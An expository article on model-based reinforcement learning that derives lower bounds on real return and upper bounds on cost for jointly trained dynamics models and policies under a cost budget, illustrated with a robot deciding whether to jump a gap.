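# Training a dynamics model and a policy on one objective that bounds real return and cost

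## What it means to train a model and a policy on one objective

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also builds a model of its environment from past experience and does much of its practice inside that model, where mistakes do no harm. Most methods train the two on separate objectives, the model to predict what happens next and the policy to collect reward. A smaller family of methods trains both on one objective, or treats them as players in one game, so that a good result in the model implies something about the result in the real environment. This matters most when the agent must also keep some harm below a limit, because an error in the model can then lead to an accident.

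### Returns, costs and budgets

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The function $p$ is the real dynamics, and the agent does not know it. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

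$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The discount $\gamma$ keeps the sum finite and makes early rewards count for more. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The real return $J_r(\pi,p)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics $p$, and $J_r(\pi,q)$ is the expected return of the same policy in a learned model $q$. The agent can compute $J_r(\pi,q)$ as often as needed, but the quantity of interest is $J_r(\pi,p)$.

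Harm gets a signal of its own, a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$, whose discounted sum has the expected value $J_c(\pi,p)$. The budget $d$ is the most that this expected cost may be. The whole problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,p)\le d,$$

which researchers call a constrained Markov decision process. Both quantities refer to the real dynamics. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem in the same way, for episodes of fixed length without a discount, and add the harder demand that every policy the agent tries while learning must also respect the budget.

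Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward may not prevent the harm. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a collision carries a penalty of −100, but the agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere or if the penalty was set on the wrong scale. A budget, which limits expected cost, rules out that trade. However, it still allows isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With a budget of 0.2 falls per run, a robot that falls once in every five runs is within its limit.

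### Likelihood training and objective mismatch

The standard loop has three steps, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give as the basic algorithm of the field: act in the environment and record the transitions, update the model, update the policy, and start again. The model update is nearly always likelihood training. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions, it looks for

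$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\log q(s'\mid s,a),$$

the model under which the recorded transitions are most probable. Reward appears nowhere in this formula. The policy update then raises $J_r(\pi,q)$, in which the recorded transitions appear only through $q$.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A robot crosses a hundred cells of floor. In ninety-nine of them, its only sensible action is to step forward, which fails harmlessly 5% of the time. The remaining cell borders a gap, where the robot can either jump, which earns 10 if it lands and nothing if it falls, or walk round, which always earns 8. In reality, half of all jumps end in a fall. Model A predicts a 6% failure rate on the ordinary cells and a 10% chance of falling when the robot jumps. Model B predicts a less accurate 10% failure rate on the ordinary cells, but correctly predicts a 50% chance of falling.

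Averaged over the cells, A's error in probability is about 0.014 and B's is about 0.050. Likelihood training also ranks A above B if the records cover all cells equally and contain only jumps at the gap. But a policy trained in A jumps, because the expected return in A is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for jumping and 8 for walking round. Its real expected return is 5, while a policy trained in B walks round and earns 8. If each fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.2, the jump's expected cost is 0.1 in model A, half the budget, but 0.5 in reality.

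Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap between what a model is trained for and what it is used for in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of the cartpole task, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 of a simulated running animal, and plotted each model's likelihood against the reward that a controller earned with it. Likelihood and reward rose together to some degree on recordings of expert behaviour, but showed no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space. They then searched for changes to the last layer of one good cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This proves that a model can have a high likelihood and still earn a much lower reward, but not that ordinary training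 often produces such a model, so the plots are better evidence about practice.

Models newer than those of 2020 still have this problem. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the outcome of an action sequence from images. To isolate the model's effect on the decision, they fixed sets of 128 candidate plans, executed every plan in a simulator, and checked which one each model would have picked. Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but significantly improved the picks in only 7. In one cube-moving case, the error fell by 23% and the picks changed in 80% of states. Of all picks in that case, 13% improved, 16% got worse, and the rest were ties.

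Their explanation is that a planner only compares candidates with each other. An error that shifts every candidate's predicted score by the same amount does not change the planner's choice, and much of the error that training removed was of this kind. This reasoning does not apply to a cost limit, because each policy's cost is compared with a fixed number. A model that understates every policy's cost by 0.2 may rank the policies perfectly and still lead to accepting some that break the limit.

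The mismatch is partly a symptom of weak models. If a model were exact everywhere, likelihood training would be enough, and by the simulation lemma, small errors everywhere lead to only a small error in return. Murphy attributes the mismatch to limited capacity. A model of images may use most of its capacity to predict the background, which fills most of the pixels, and neglect the small moving object that matters. He also describes DreamerV4, whose model, trained on 2,500 hours of Minecraft play, is accurate enough to train policies without fresh real data. Scale helps, but the decisive states in a safety problem are often rare, so even a large model has little data on them, and they barely affect an average over the data. Better models also have not settled the question of how to evaluate models. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that judging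 today's models by the visual quality of their predictions repeats the old mismatch.

Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers on fixing this problem into four groups of methods: those that correct for training on the wrong distribution of data, those that treat learning the model and choosing actions as one probabilistic inference problem, those that train the model to reproduce values rather than states, and those that pass the reward signal back through the planner into the model. Not all of these methods come with a guarantee. A model trained to help the policy can still predict a return or cost that differs from the real one, so the bound matters as much as the shared objective.

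### Which way a bound has to err

A lower bound on return is a number $L$, computable from the model and the data, with $L\le J_r(\pi,p)$. An upper bound on cost is a number $U$ with $U\ge J_c(\pi,p)$. Both hold only under stated conditions, and most of the work in judging a method is checking them. When the conditions hold, the constrained problem becomes tractable within the model, because we can raise $L$ while keeping $U\le d$. The real cost is then within budget, since $J_c(\pi,p)\le U\le d$.

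The objective must bound return from below and cost from above. An agent that overestimates return can give up a sound policy for a worse one, and an agent that underestimates cost can break its limit while predicting that it will stay within it. Model A makes both errors for the jump, predicting a return of 9 and a cost of 0.1. Ordinary training does not prevent these errors. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the expected return in a learned model, which most methods maximise, is not a lower bound on the real return. It also criticises an earlier method, VMBPO, in which the model and policy share an objective that bounds return from above. That objective rewards variance, so a policy with a slightly lower average return can score higher if its returns vary widely enough.

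A valid bound can also be useless. Zero, for example, is a lower bound on any return with non-negative rewards. Suppose a method gives $L=4$ for walking round the gap and $L=4.5$ for the jump. Both bounds hold, since the real returns are 8 and 5, but the agent picks the jump because its bound is higher, even though its return is lower. A loose upper bound on cost can make the agent reject a policy that meets its budget. With $U=0.3$ and a budget of 0.2, it must discard a policy whose real cost may be only 0.15. This gives up reward but harms nobody, and it is usually the better mistake.

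### Cooperation, opposition and separate aims

In the cooperative relation, the model and the policy are both trained to maximise one joint objective. Eysenbach and colleagues' objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of real return. It adds a correction term to the reward, the log ratio of real to modelled transition probability, which penalises transitions that are more likely under the model than in reality. The model is thus trained to generate trajectories that look real and earn a high return.

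These two demands conflict, and the best model for the purpose is a tilted one that makes high-return trajectories more probable than they really are. At the gap, such a model predicts landings more often than they occur. The correction term is meant to remove the resulting excess from the return. It doesn't correct a separate count of falls, which will be too low if taken directly from the tilted model.

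The adversarial relation also uses one number, but the model lowers what the policy raises. The model may choose anything within an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, the collection of models regarded as consistent with the data, and the policy looks for $\max_\pi\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}J_r(\pi,q)$. Its demand on the model is to be as unfavourable as the data allow. If the real dynamics belong to the set, both bounds follow at once, because the worst member cannot be better than the real one:

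$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}J_r(\pi,q)\le J_r(\pi,p),\qquad \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}J_c(\pi,q)\ge J_c(\pi,p).$$

Suppose the robot's records are consistent with any fall rate from 30% to 70%. In the worst case, 70%, the jump has a return of 3 and a cost of 0.7. The real values are 5 and 0.5, so the worst case underestimates the return and overestimates the cost, and both bounds hold. In general, the worst case for return and the worst case for cost are different models. For example, a model in which the robot only stalls lowers both the return and the cost, so it can be the worst case for return but not for cost.

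Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable. Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number of plausible models and require the policy to meet a tightened cost limit in every one. With enough draws, there is a high probability that at least one model is close enough to the real dynamics that a policy meeting the tightened limit in it is also safe in reality. The guarantee requires a known bound on how far the real dynamics depart from a prior model, and at least one policy that is safe in every initially plausible model. The theory can require many draws, but far fewer sufficed in their experiments.

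In the general-sum relation, each player has its own objective. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the familiar loop as a game in which the policy maximises return in the model and the model minimises prediction error on the states the policy visits. The model therefore needs to be accurate only on those states. A self-driving car, they note, should not need an accurate model of all the ways it could tumble and crash. They prove that when neither player can improve much, the policy is close to the best possible in the real environment, up to the remaining errors and a term for how well the model covers the states the best policy would visit.

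At the gap, this game corrects model A. The policy jumps, half the jumps fail, the new records raise the estimated fall rate towards 50%, and the policy switches to walking round. The falls along the way were real, though, and counted against the budget. The opposite error can persist. If the real fall rate were 10% and the first model estimated 90%, the robot would always walk round and never collect the records that would correct the model, which is the situation the coverage term describes. This error lowers the return but does not use up the budget, so for cost the dangerous errors in this relation are the optimistic ones, which the agent discovers by falling.

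### The order of work

Building a method of this kind for a task with a cost limit has to start with the bound, because the bound determines what a value computed in the model implies about the real one and which conditions need checking. The training set-up comes next, which means deciding how to estimate any term that involves the unknown real dynamics, whether the model works on raw observations or on a learned summary of them, and whether the policy or the model moves first. The cost limit can be added only after that, and it needs its own upper bound on real cost.

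After training, researchers test the policy in fresh trials in the real environment, or in a simulator that stands in for it. These trials can reveal model exploitation, in which the policy gains return through the model's errors with no matching gain in reality. Joint training adds the risk that the model learns errors that make the policy look better than it is, because training rewards those errors. Finally, researchers train the same agent by likelihood, with the same data and amount of computation, to check whether the joint objective improved the policy.

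## Bounding real return by the model's errors where the policy goes

The oldest way to relate a policy's return in a model to its real return is to measure the model's error and bound how much that error could change the return. If the predicted return is off by at most some slack, the prediction minus the slack is a lower bound on real return. Likewise, the predicted cost plus its own slack is an upper bound on real cost. The slack has to be computed from errors that can be measured, and it is hard to make it small enough to be useful.

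### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The lemma measures the error of a single transition by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities of each next state. For the robot at the gap, model A predicts a 10% chance of a fall, but the real chance is 50%, so the distance is 0.40.

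Suppose this distance is at most $e$ for every state and action, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$\bigl|J_r(\pi,q)-J_r(\pi,p)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof swaps model transitions for real ones, one at a time. Let $W_t$ be the expected return when the first $t$ transitions follow the real dynamics and all later ones follow the model. Then $W_0$ is the return in the model, and $W_t$ approaches the real return as $t$ grows. $W_t$ and $W_{t+1}$ differ in a single transition, after which both continue in the model. Writing $V_q(s')$ for the expected return in the model from state $s'$ onwards,

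$$W_t-W_{t+1}=\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\bigl(q(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)V_q(s')\Bigr],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ come from running the policy in reality. $V_q$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a share $e$ of the probability changes the sum by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounts $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives the lemma. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how long the consequences of an error last, and the other how many steps there are on which to make one.

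Suppose a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at any step, so $e=0.01$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the slack is 0.9 and the largest possible return is 10. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases these to 99 and 100. A predicted return of 95 would then give a lower bound of −4, which is weaker than the lower bound of 0 that already holds.

Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it charges a fresh $e$ at every step, and so eventually counts more misplaced probability than there is. They track the overlap between the real and modelled distributions instead. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e)^t$, which leads to a slack of

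$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

For $e=0.01$ this is 0.83 out of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, hardly an improvement, and 49.7 out of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. They also prove that no smaller bound is possible from $e$ and $\gamma$ alone, using a pair of environments that are essentially a machine and a faulty model of it. The machine earns 1 per step but has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good, and the model leaves breakdowns out. At $\gamma=0.99$ the model predicts a return of 100, while the real return is 50.3. A tighter bound therefore requires more knowledge about where the errors are.

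The same argument applies to cost if each step's cost also lies between 0 and 1, except that the slack is added to the prediction. If a breakdown costs 1 per step forever, the model that omits breakdowns predicts a cost of 0, while the real cost is 49.7. Meeting a small budget requires a very small $e$. With a budget of 0.2, even a policy with a predicted cost of 0 passes only if $e$ is below about 0.002 at $\gamma=0.9$, or 0.00002 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the cost bound is too loose for any policy to pass, the agent has no policy to run, whereas a loose bound on return still leaves it with one.

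### Counting errors where the policy goes

The lemma uses the largest error anywhere, including in places the policy never reaches. Adding up the differences $W_t-W_{t+1}$ before bounding them gives an exact equation, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, call the telescoping lemma:

$$J_r(\pi,q)-J_r(\pi,p)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\bigl(q(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)V_q(s')\Bigr].$$

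Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$ under the real dynamics. An error therefore counts in proportion to how often the policy encounters it and how much it changes the value of what comes next. At the gap, model A overestimates the probability of landing by 0.40. Leaving discounting aside, a landing is worth 10 and a fall 0, so the model overstates the return by 4, predicting 9 when the real return is 5. For cost, a fall counts as 1 and a landing as 0, so the same error understates the cost by 0.40. An error that hardly affects return can still greatly affect cost, because the two sums use different values $V_q$.

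Replacing $V_q$ by its largest possible range gives a bound that needs only the average error over the policy's own visits:

$$\bigl|J_r(\pi,q)-J_r(\pi,p)\bigr|\le\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\bigl[\mathrm{TV}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s,a),q(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The largest error in model A is 0.40, at the jump. With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives a slack of 36 times the largest reward, although no return can exceed 10 times that reward. If 1% of a policy's visits are to the jump and the error is 0.01 everywhere else, the average error is 0.0139 and the slack falls to 1.25 times the largest reward. For a policy that always walks round, the error at the jump does not affect the average.

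Likelihood training tightens this form of the bound, provided the transitions come from the policy under evaluation. Total variation is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, which is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$. Since $p$ is fixed, raising the average of $\log q$, the log-likelihood, lowers the divergence. Because of the square root, halving the slack takes a fourfold reduction in the divergence.

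However, $d_\pi$ depends on the real dynamics and changes with every update to the policy. One way around this is to assume that the recorded data cover every policy of interest, meaning that none visits any state and action more than $K$ times as often as the data do. Then $K$ times the average error on the data bounds the average error for all those policies. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, derive guarantees of this kind for models trained against a policy chosen to maximize the gap between real and predicted return. They call the coverage constant the critical bottleneck and say that the guarantee is void where the data miss the states such a policy would visit. The methods below follow one policy as it changes, so they don't need data that cover every policy.

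### Staying near a reference policy

Luo and colleagues collect trajectories with a reference policy and accept a bound that holds only for policies close to it. Write $\kappa$ for $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and define the value error at a state and action as the difference between the model's value for the next state it predicts and its value for the real next state. For any policy within distance $\delta$ of the reference, they prove

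$$J_r(\pi,p)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi,q)-\kappa\,\bar\varepsilon-\kappa^2\delta\,\varepsilon_{\max},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average size of the value error on states the reference policy visited and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is its maximum over all states. The term with $\delta$ pays for using the reference policy's visits in place of the new policy's. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa$ is 99, so this term is at least as large as the other as soon as $\delta$ reaches about 0.01. The restriction applies only to the policy. The model may be any in its class, since a poor one simply incurs a larger penalty.

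Each round then chooses the policy and the model together to maximise the right-hand side, runs the new policy to collect fresh data, and makes that policy the next reference. If the model class contains the real dynamics and each maximisation is exact, real return never falls from one round to the next. The new policy's real return is at least the maximum of the bound, which is at least the bound's value for the old policy paired with the real dynamics. The penalty is zero for that pair, so the bound's value there equals the old policy's real return.

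The inequality holds for every model, including one trained to raise predicted return. But in practice the penalty is estimated from a limited number of trajectories, and the maximisation will favour models whose errors do not show up in that sample. The term $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is even harder to estimate, because it is a maximum over states that may never have appeared in the data. The guarantee of steady improvement covers only return, so real cost can rise in every round unless a cost bound, with value errors measured in cost, constrains the choice of model and policy.

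The algorithm that Luo and colleagues ran, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), drops the limit on how far the policy may move. It also trains the model only on prediction error over several steps, while the policy trains on return in the model. They had found that training the model to raise the return as well made training unstable and generally did not help. SLBO alternates small updates to the model and the policy, which they credit with keeping the policy from overfitting to any one version of the model. SLBO did well on their benchmarks, but those results are not evidence for the joint objective, and SLBO as run does not compute a valid lower bound.

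The experiments did support one detail of the theory. If similar states have similar values, the bound is proportional to the distance between predicted and real next states, not to its square. Training on the squared distance, as is usual, gave significantly worse results on four of the five tasks than training on the distance itself.

### One lower bound for a fixed set of data

An agent that cannot collect new trajectories has to bound the return of its current policy from records that another policy made. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, do this by reweighting the records. Let $b$ be the behaviour policy, the one that produced the data, and $d_b$ its discounted share of visits. The importance weight

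$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}$$

is the factor by which the new policy visits a state and action more often than the old one did. An average over the records with these weights equals an average over the new policy's visits. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with return as defined here (they multiply it by $1-\gamma$), their lower bound is

$$J_r(\pi,p)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi,q)-\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{D_\pi(p,q)},$$

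$$D_\pi(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\Bigl[\omega(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(a'\mid s')\,\big\|\,q(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The derivation starts from the telescoping equation, bounds the values by their range, and moves from total variation to KL divergence. Yang and colleagues then enlarge the divergence to compare pairs of next state and next action. This equals the divergence between $p$ and $q$ plus a non-negative term for the difference between $b$ and $\pi$. The added term loosens the bound and leaves a penalty even when the model is perfect, but the model and the policy can now both optimise the same quantity.

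With the policy fixed, the only part of $D_\pi$ that depends on the model is $-\mathbb{E}[\omega(s,a)\log q(s'\mid s,a)]$. Training the model therefore means maximising the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, each weighted by $\omega(s,a)$. With the model fixed, the policy maximises its return in the model minus a penalty for transitions and actions unlike the recorded ones.

In the robot example, model A scored higher under ordinary likelihood training when the jump made up 1% of the records. Under weighted likelihood, model B scores higher once the jump makes up more than about 3% of the policy's visits. But a policy that crosses the floor once per run also meets the gap on about one step in a hundred, so its weights are all close to 1 and model A still scores higher. The weights correct for how often the policy meets an error but not for the error's consequences. The value error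 of Luo and colleagues does include those consequences. Failing on an ordinary cell causes only a short delay, while a wrong landing probability changes the return by several points.

Yang and colleagues also simplified the policy's objective before running it. They replaced the KL divergence with a related measure that a discriminator network can estimate by trying to tell recorded samples from generated ones. They also dropped the square root and the importance weights from the policy's penalty, and tuned its strength by hand because the theoretical constant is unknown. After these changes, the policy's objective is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on real return. The simplified version averaged 83.8 on benchmarks where a version that kept the theorem's weighted divergence averaged 10.2, a gap that Yang and colleagues suggest comes from unstable estimation. The bound is best read as the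 reason for the design, since it does not guarantee how well the resulting policies perform.

### Why the weights are hard to estimate

Neither $d_\pi$ nor $d_b$ is available as a formula. The data contain samples from $d_b$, but the agent has no samples from $d_\pi$ in the real environment. A classical remedy multiplies the ratios $\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$ along each recorded trajectory to get a weight. This requires knowing the behaviour policy $b$, and the weights can become very large. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and the variance can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

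Weights on single states and actions avoid these products. They satisfy a balance equation: the policy's visits to a state consist of the runs that start there and the discounted transitions into it. Several earlier methods enforce this equation by training an adversary to find violations. Yang and colleagues say these methods are unstable because two-player training of neural networks is already difficult and because the two main terms in the gradient almost cancel when $\gamma$ is near 1. On data from a simulated walking robot, one method's weights were mostly near 0 at first and mostly near 1 later, with long tails, while another's drifted towards very small and very large values.

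Their own method multiplies the balance equation by the policy's current estimate of value, averages both sides over the data, and trains the weights to shrink the difference. The weights were well-behaved throughout training, but they may not be correct, because one averaged equation does not determine the weight of every state. They prove that, for a finite environment and exact quantities, repeated updates converge if the new policy stays close to the old one. But at a state where no run begins, this condition would require the new policy to give every action less probability than the old policy did, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The proof therefore covers only environments in which a run can start in any state, though convergence may hold more widely.

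### Matching the gradient instead of the return

Many agents improve their policy by following the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise return fastest. Such an agent needs the model only for estimating this gradient, not the return itself. In *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020) therefore train the model to minimise the distance between the gradient computed using the model and the gradient estimated from real data, an approach they call PAML.

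Suppose the robot jumps with probability $\theta$ and otherwise walks round. Its return is $10P\theta+8(1-\theta)$, where $P$ is the chance of landing, and the slope is $10P-8$. In reality the slope is −3, so the robot should jump less. Computed entirely in model A, the slope is +1, which has the wrong sign. In model B it is −3. In the version of PAML that Abachi and colleagues analyse, the model supplies only the states the policy will visit, and a separate estimate learned from real data supplies their values. That estimate would already reflect the real fall rate, but only because the robot had fallen often enough to learn it.

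They bound the gradient error by the model's average transition error, multiplied by a constant that measures how far the policy's visits depart from the data. The bound grows with $Q_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest value of any action. For rewards between 0 and 1, $Q_{\max}$ can reach the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this factor can grow as the cube of the horizon, compared with the square in the simulation lemma. They then use the bound on the gradient error to bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best one in its class.

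None of this bounds the error in the model's predicted return, because an error that shifts every policy's return equally leaves the gradient unchanged. As with the ranking of plans, a shift like this in predicted cost still matters when cost has a fixed limit, so an agent that uses PAML has to estimate cost another way, such as through trials in the real environment.

D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2020) also aim for an accurate gradient in *Gradient-Aware Model-Based Policy Search*, which introduces GAMPS. Like PAML, GAMPS bounds gradient error rather than return. D'Oro and colleagues use the bound to derive weights for ordinary likelihood training. According to Abachi and colleagues, GAMPS uses the model only to compute values and takes states from real data. Yang and colleagues object that GAMPS multiplies ratios along whole trajectories and so inherits their variance.

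Two methods from 2023 again analyze the policy's performance directly. In *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues judge a model by whether the current policy meets the same distribution of transitions in the model as in reality. They derive this criterion from a lower bound on return and reduce it to importance-weighted likelihood training, so their method belongs in the same group as that of Yang and colleagues. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues express the difference in real return between the learned policy and a comparison policy, such as an expert's, in terms of the comparison policy's advantage in the model and the model's errors in predicting the value of next states. This can show that the learned policy is nearly as good as the expert's, but it doesn't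 bound return itself or gradient error. It would help with a cost budget only if the expert's cost were already known.

### When the policy leaves the data

This route suits tasks with a short effective horizon, a policy that changes in small steps, and data that cover what the policy does. Its bounds are in units of return, and the weighted versions need only a small change to existing likelihood training. If fresh data are easy and safe to collect, the approach of Luo and colleagues is the natural choice, because each new reference policy re-establishes the bound. If the data are fixed, importance weights serve the same purpose as long as the learned policy overlaps with the one that collected the data. PAML and GAMPS make sense when the agent needs a direction in which to improve the policy and has some other check on cost.

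As the policy moves away from its data, the weights first become unreliable and then undefined. Suppose a policy spends half its time on transitions that make up 1% of 10,000 records. Those 100 records get a weight of 50 each and the rest about 0.5, which gives the whole set an effective sample size of about 400 by the usual measure. The estimated model error then depends mostly on those 100 transitions. The weights also go out of date as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues re-estimated theirs every 100 passes of training, while the policy changed continually.

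No weighting of the data can account for the model's errors in situations the data don't cover. If the robot's records show it only walking round and never jumping, the average error over those records is the same whether the model predicts that 10% of jumps end in a fall or 50%. Suppose the jump's real cost is 0.5, its predicted cost is 0.1, and the budget is 0.2. An agent that computes its slack from the records would add almost nothing to the predicted cost and would accept the jump. Model exploitation makes this worse, because the model can overrate a policy most where there are no records to correct it.

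The agent can keep the policy near the data, as the penalty of Yang and colleagues does, and give up any reward further away, or it can collect the missing records. Dann and colleagues show how to search for them efficiently by treating the model's one-step error as a reward and training a policy to collect as much of it as possible in the real environment. The highest total such a policy can reach, multiplied by a constant that depends on how smoothly values vary between states, bounds the gap between predicted and real return for every policy of interest. But because this search runs in the real environment, the robot would again have to fall to learn the fall rate.

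## Deriving a lower bound on return that both model and policy can raise

The bounds in the previous section subtract an allowance for the model's errors from the return in the model. Mismatched No More (MnM), by Eysenbach and colleagues, instead puts the allowance into the reward as the correction term. The expected sum of the adjusted rewards is then at most the logarithm of the real return, for every model and every policy, however far the policy has moved from the data. The same policy maximizes both the return and its logarithm, because the logarithm rises whenever the return does.

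### A bound for whole trajectories

The derivation uses a technique from statistics called the evidence lower bound. Suppose a trajectory's return were the probability that it solves the task. The expected return would then be the overall probability of success, and the trajectory would be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences the outcome. Summing over all values of a latent variable is rarely feasible, so statisticians sample from a more convenient distribution and accept a lower bound. Here that distribution comes from the learned model.

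Let $p^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory when the policy runs under the real dynamics, and $q^\pi(\tau)$ its probability in the model. Then

$$\log J_r(\pi,p)=\log\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}R(\tau)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}\Bigr].$$

The equality replaces an average over real trajectories with a weighted average over modelled ones. The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards. The probabilities of the starting state and of the actions are the same in $p^\pi$ and $q^\pi$ and cancel. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the real and modelled probabilities of the transition at step $t$, this leaves

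$$\log\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{q^\pi(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

Each term of this sum is the correction for one transition. A single correction can be positive, when the model gives a transition too little probability, but its average under the model is minus a KL divergence and so never exceeds zero. The logarithm also turns a product of ratios into a sum. This avoids the products that made the trajectory weights of the previous section so variable, but it gives an inequality instead of an equality.

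In a one-step example, two equally likely outcomes have returns of 1 and 4, so the real return is 2.5. For four models of this step, the table gives the bound, converted back from logarithms, and the return each model predicts without correction.

| Modelled probabilities of 1 and 4 | Bound, with correction | Return in the model, without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 (real dynamics) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
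| 0.20 and 0.80 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 2.28 | 3.85 |

The real dynamics give a bound of 2, because the correction is zero and the average of $\log 1$ and $\log 4$ is $\log 2$. The tilted model in the third row gives exactly 2.5. In that model, the poor outcome scores $\log 1+\log(0.5/0.2)$ and the good one scores $\log 4+\log(0.5/0.8)$, both of which equal $\log 2.5\approx 0.916$. Without the correction, the same model predicts a return of 3.4. Tilting further lowers the bound again because the penalty grows faster than the predicted return.

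### From a trajectory to its steps

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step, and the logarithm of a discounted sum does not split into one. Eysenbach and colleagues get round this by imagining that each run stops at a random step $H$, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^H$. The return equals the expected reward at the stopping step, divided by $1-\gamma$. They then apply Jensen's inequality twice, once to the average over stopping steps and once to the average over trajectories, and obtain

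$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,q)=\mathbb{E}_{q^\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Bigr],$$

$$\tilde r_t=(1-\gamma)\log r(s_t,a_t)+\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

The theorem is that $\log J_r(\pi,p)\ge\mathcal{L}(\pi,q)$ for any model and any policy. The last term of $\tilde r_t$ is a constant, so it doesn't affect the training of either one. The log-reward has a factor of $1-\gamma$ because a reward counts only if the run stops at its step, while a correction counts in every run that reaches that step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the correction therefore has a hundred times the weight of the log-reward.

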